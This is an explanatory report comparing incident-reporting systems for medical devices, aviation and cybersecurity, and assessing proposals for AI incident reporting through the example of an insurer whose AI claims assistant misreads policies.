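If a US hospital learns that a medical device may have seriously injured a patient, it must tell the manufacturer within ten working days. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a neutral body that has no power to punish them. Banks warn one another about cyberattacks through a shared organisation. These systems are decades old, so there is some evidence on how well they work.

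### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out the path of a report:

1. A hospital, nursing home or outpatient facility must report a suspected device-related death to both the manufacturer and the FDA within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, and to the FDA only if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is.
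2. An importer that learns of a death or serious injury must tell the manufacturer and the FDA within 30 days. It must also tell the manufacturer about dangerous malfunctions, meaning those likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again.
3. The manufacturer must keep a file of complaints and have a procedure for evaluating them. It normally has 30 days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent substantial harm to the public.
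4. The FDA reviews the report and adds it to a public database.

This is close to what the insurer lacks. The customer is legally required to report to the company that can fix the product, and that company has to evaluate the report. But hospitals don't have to report near misses, where a malfunction hurts nobody.

The FDA receives over two million medical device reports a year, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Manufacturers file about 90% of the reports in its central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. In March 2026, the FDA launched a single platform for reports about all the products it regulates, with device reports due to be added by the end of May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the platform makes reports easier to search but doesn't change who must file them.

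#### Missing and late reports

Many hospitals have not followed the rules. In late 2015, the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after several prominent safety problems and found that 12 had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly (KFF Health News, *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*). Some had no proper procedure for reporting to the FDA or the manufacturer (Healthcare Finance News). The FDA chose hospitals linked to known problems, so 12 out of 17 isn't a national rate, but its head of devices, Jeffrey Shuren, believed these hospitals were "not unique" (Hospital Network, 2016).

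Manufacturers often report late too. Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million reports that manufacturers filed from September 2019 to December 2022. According to Physician's Weekly, 71% were filed within 30 days. Becker's Hospital Review's *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* says 13.6% were late, over two-thirds of these by more than six months. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates.

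A manufacturer can also receive reports and do too little about them. Philips Respironics received thousands of reports about its breathing machines between 2010 and 2021, while parts inside them were breaking down and releasing toxic material, according to CEPR, a think tank that wants stricter regulation.

It is hard to tell how many injuries the system has prevented. The FDA warns that reports alone can't show how common a problem is or what caused it, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often people use each device. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) argues that regulators also need to search routine health care data for signs of harm. The insurer's weekly test claims serve a similar purpose.

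### AI devices in the FDA's database

The FDA has authorised hundreds of medical devices that contain AI, and its database shows that a mature reporting system can still handle AI failures rather badly.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 63% of the reports. Their makers may have been more diligent about reporting, so this share doesn't show that the products were bad. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, but the four most-reported product types in its table make up only 82%.

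The reports often lacked basic facts. The event date was missing from 32% of reports about AI devices, compared with 22% for devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. Some classifications were also misleading. The database recorded two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but neither report gave any reason to blame the device.

Often nobody can tell whether the AI was at fault. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports. AI might have contributed to the event in 25% of them, and another 34% contained too little information to decide. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a separate analysis of 266 safety events, in which 82% involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed and only 11% involved the device itself,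 including its algorithms. The insurer's badly scanned policy would count as a data acquisition problem.

Some failures don't fit into a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The device is wrong overall, but a doctor who sees one healthy patient has nothing to report, because an 80% estimate allows for one healthy patient in five. The insurer has the same difficulty when its assistant's error rate rises from 1% to 2%.

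*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether reports lead to action. The researchers searched the FDA's database and safety notices manufacturers issued in 18 European countries for postmarket records of 903 AI devices.

| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
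| FDA database and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| FDA database only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with reports or notices were much more likely to be recalled, which suggests that these records contain useful warnings. But about half of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source. Their makers may have found the faults themselves, or the search by device and manufacturer name may have missed some records.

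Updates make old reports harder to use. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis that found 45% of radiology AI devices had received new software versions. A report about such a device may describe a version that no longer exists. The language models behind business products probably change more often than radiology software.

### Aviation

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses the fear of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so it has NASA, which can do neither, collect the reports.

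Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing display and climbs to the wrong altitude, but no other aircraft is nearby. The pilot describes the mistake in a report to NASA. Analysts read the report and can phone the pilot with questions. They remove anything that could identify the pilot, return the identifying part of the form as proof of filing, and put the anonymous account in a public database. If the account reveals a serious hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or another organisation that can correct it, but NASA can't order anyone to act.

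The FAA can't use the report against the pilot, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it will normally waive the penalty as long as the mistake was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the pilot has no recent violations. This gives the pilot a selfish reason to report, which the insurer's claims handlers don't have.

The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. Wei and Heim describe it as the gold standard for voluntary reporting and cite evidence that it has revealed hazards unknown from other sources. It is much less clear how many accidents it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period.

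According to the full version of Wei and Heim's paper, the FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers, and one study estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the agency's databases. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The rate is probably high partly because these collisions are rarely anyone's fault.

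A neutral operator isn't enough to make people report. NASA also runs a confidential system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. AI failures also occur in every kind of business, while a pilot's report always concerns aviation.

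Reports are also technically harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation. With the pilot's name deleted, a story about a confusing display can still be enough for an expert to recognise the hazard. An engineer investigating a wrong insurance summary needs the prompt, the policy and the model version, so a neutral body for AI would have to collect this evidence and pass it on without revealing the insurer.

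### Cybersecurity

Many industries have an *information sharing and analysis centre*, a group through which member companies warn one another about cyberattacks. Banks and insurers, for example, have one for financial services.

When criminals attack a member, its security team sends the group technical details, such as the internet address the attack came from, and marks how widely others may share them. The group's staff compare the details with other reports, hide the member's name on request, and warn other members, who can then block the same address. Members have good reason to contribute because they may later need warnings from others.

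Most of this sharing happens in private, so outsiders can't easily count the warnings or measure how many attacks they stop. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for CSET (Dixon and Frase, 2024), describes some weaknesses of voluntary sharing. Companies struggled to find reliable information about threats and were unsure what they could legally share.

The US government has therefore increasingly made reporting mandatory. A 2022 law directed the cybersecurity agency CISA to write rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Mandatory reporting has been effective in places, but by 2023 there were at least 45 reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, and some were duplicates.

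The best evidence that reporting helps comes from state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. A study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that these laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. AI contracts that require notice only of a "breach of security" leave room for the same behaviour.

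A sector group could warn other insurers that a claims assistant was confusing leaks with burst pipes, so they could check their own summaries the same day, before anyone knew the cause. The medical and aviation systems might not help in this way. But the warning would reach the software vendor only if the vendor was a member or someone forwarded it. Members would also need to know which of them used the same model, and many don't know which model they use.

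### Comparing the three designs

Wei and Heim studied nine industries and compared reporting systems by their goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. The table applies this framework to the three systems and adds a last row for the insurer's main concern.

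| | Medical devices | Aviation (NASA) | Cybersecurity sector groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Oversight of manufacturers, and learning | Learning | Protecting members |
| Who reports | Hospitals, importers, manufacturers | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | Member companies |
| Who receives the report | Manufacturer, FDA or both | NASA | The group, then its members |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Security |
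| How close to harm | Death or serious injury; also dangerous malfunctions for manufacturers and importers | Hazards and near misses | Attacks, failed attacks and vulnerabilities |
| Mandatory? | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the recipient | Removed by NASA | Can be hidden from other members |
| What happens next | Manufacturer evaluates; possible recall | Alerts, research, public database | Warnings to members |
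| Does it reach the company that can fix the fault? | Yes, directly | If NASA alerts that company | If the company is a member or someone contacts it |

The medical system is the best model for getting a report to the right company, but its threshold for reporting is too high for most AI failures. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none, so a rule limited to grave harm would miss nearly all of them.

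Its deadlines would also add up in a long supply chain. A hospital can usually read the manufacturer's name on the device and write to the company directly. But if the insurer, its vendor and the platform each took ten working days to pass on a report, the model developer would receive it after six weeks and might already have replaced the model.

The two approaches could be combined. The law or a contract could require customers to report serious failures to the vendor, and reports of smaller ones could get some of the protection that aviation reports get. In a survey of health care providers, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. The insurer's lawyers would probably feel the same way. But a policyholder whose claim was wrongly refused might need those reports as evidence.

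### CSET's proposal for AI

Dixon and Frase want the US government to set common minimum rules for AI incident reports, which each agency could adapt to its own field. Their system would have three parts:

- *Mandatory reporting*, in which organisations must report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- *Voluntary reporting*, in which organisations and individuals can report incidents that the mandatory rules don't cover.
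- *Citizen reporting*, which is open to the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

Evidence from healthcare and road safety strongly suggests that voluntary reporting is not enough, although the figures exaggerate the difference between voluntary and mandatory reporting. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in hospitals from 1998 to 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state in a similar period. But the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, which may explain part of the gap. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021, then recorded 522 crashes in under two years after it made reporting mandatory. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts investigations and the second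 counts reports, and the number of cars with these systems was growing.

The evidence that reporting made patients safer is weaker. New York used its data to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part, and these errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. With numbers this small, chance could easily produce such a fall.

The insurer could use the voluntary route, but its report would go to an agency or professional body. Dixon and Frase deliberately leave out complaints that customers send to companies, so the report would reach the vendor or the model developer only if that agency or body forwarded it.

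Two of their other ideas would be more useful for finding the cause. One is an independent agency that would investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. It could examine the whole supply chain, but it would be unlikely to have time for errors in insurance summaries. The other is to give AI systems automatic recorders, like the flight recorders on aircraft. A recorder that saved the prompt, the documents and the model version would help with ordinary failures too, as long as the insurer's privacy rules allowed keeping that data.

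### The California working group's proposal

In 2025, a group of experts advising California on frontier AI policy similarly proposed requiring model developers to report certain incidents to the government and letting the businesses and people who use their models report voluntarily. The group recommended starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and expanding it as reports revealed new risks, because earlier systems with broad criteria had collected too much irrelevant information.

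SB 53, which California passed later that year, resembles this design and also starts with a narrow scope. The experts also wanted agencies to share reports with regulators that know the field, such as the state's insurance regulator in the insurer's case. Agencies could pass anonymized findings to other companies that would benefit.

That last step could bring the insurer's discovery to the model developer, but only if an official decides it is worth sharing. A state office might share a flaw that helps criminals attack a power grid, but it is much less likely to share a misread plumbing clause. The experts acknowledged that reviewing reports is expensive and that people often fail to report even when the law requires it.

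Neither proposal solves the problem of shared models. If 50 vendors build on the same model, an agency could receive 50 reports about 50 products and not notice that they describe one flaw. The agency would need to know which model each product used on the day of the failure. Customers usually can't provide that information, so the rules would have to require vendors to add it.

### A sharing group for AI

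The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The plan concerned threats to critical infrastructure security, so the centre would probably not cover misstated exclusions. It is unclear whether the centre has begun work.

Model developers already have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A developer that learns of a flaw can therefore alert others whose models may share it. But the insurer isn't a member, and its report would first have to reach a developer through the usual chain.

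The insurer may do better with a group it already belongs to. A sector group for financial companies could collect wrong AI summaries as well as attacks, remove the names, and turn them into test claims that every member could run. If 20 insurers ran the same 200 claims through their own assistants, they could see which products failed and ask the vendors of those products which models they use. Vendors would find it harder to dismiss a complaint when several customers had the same evidence. The group would need advice on competition law before its members compared suppliers, and its security staff would need help from people who understand insurance policies.
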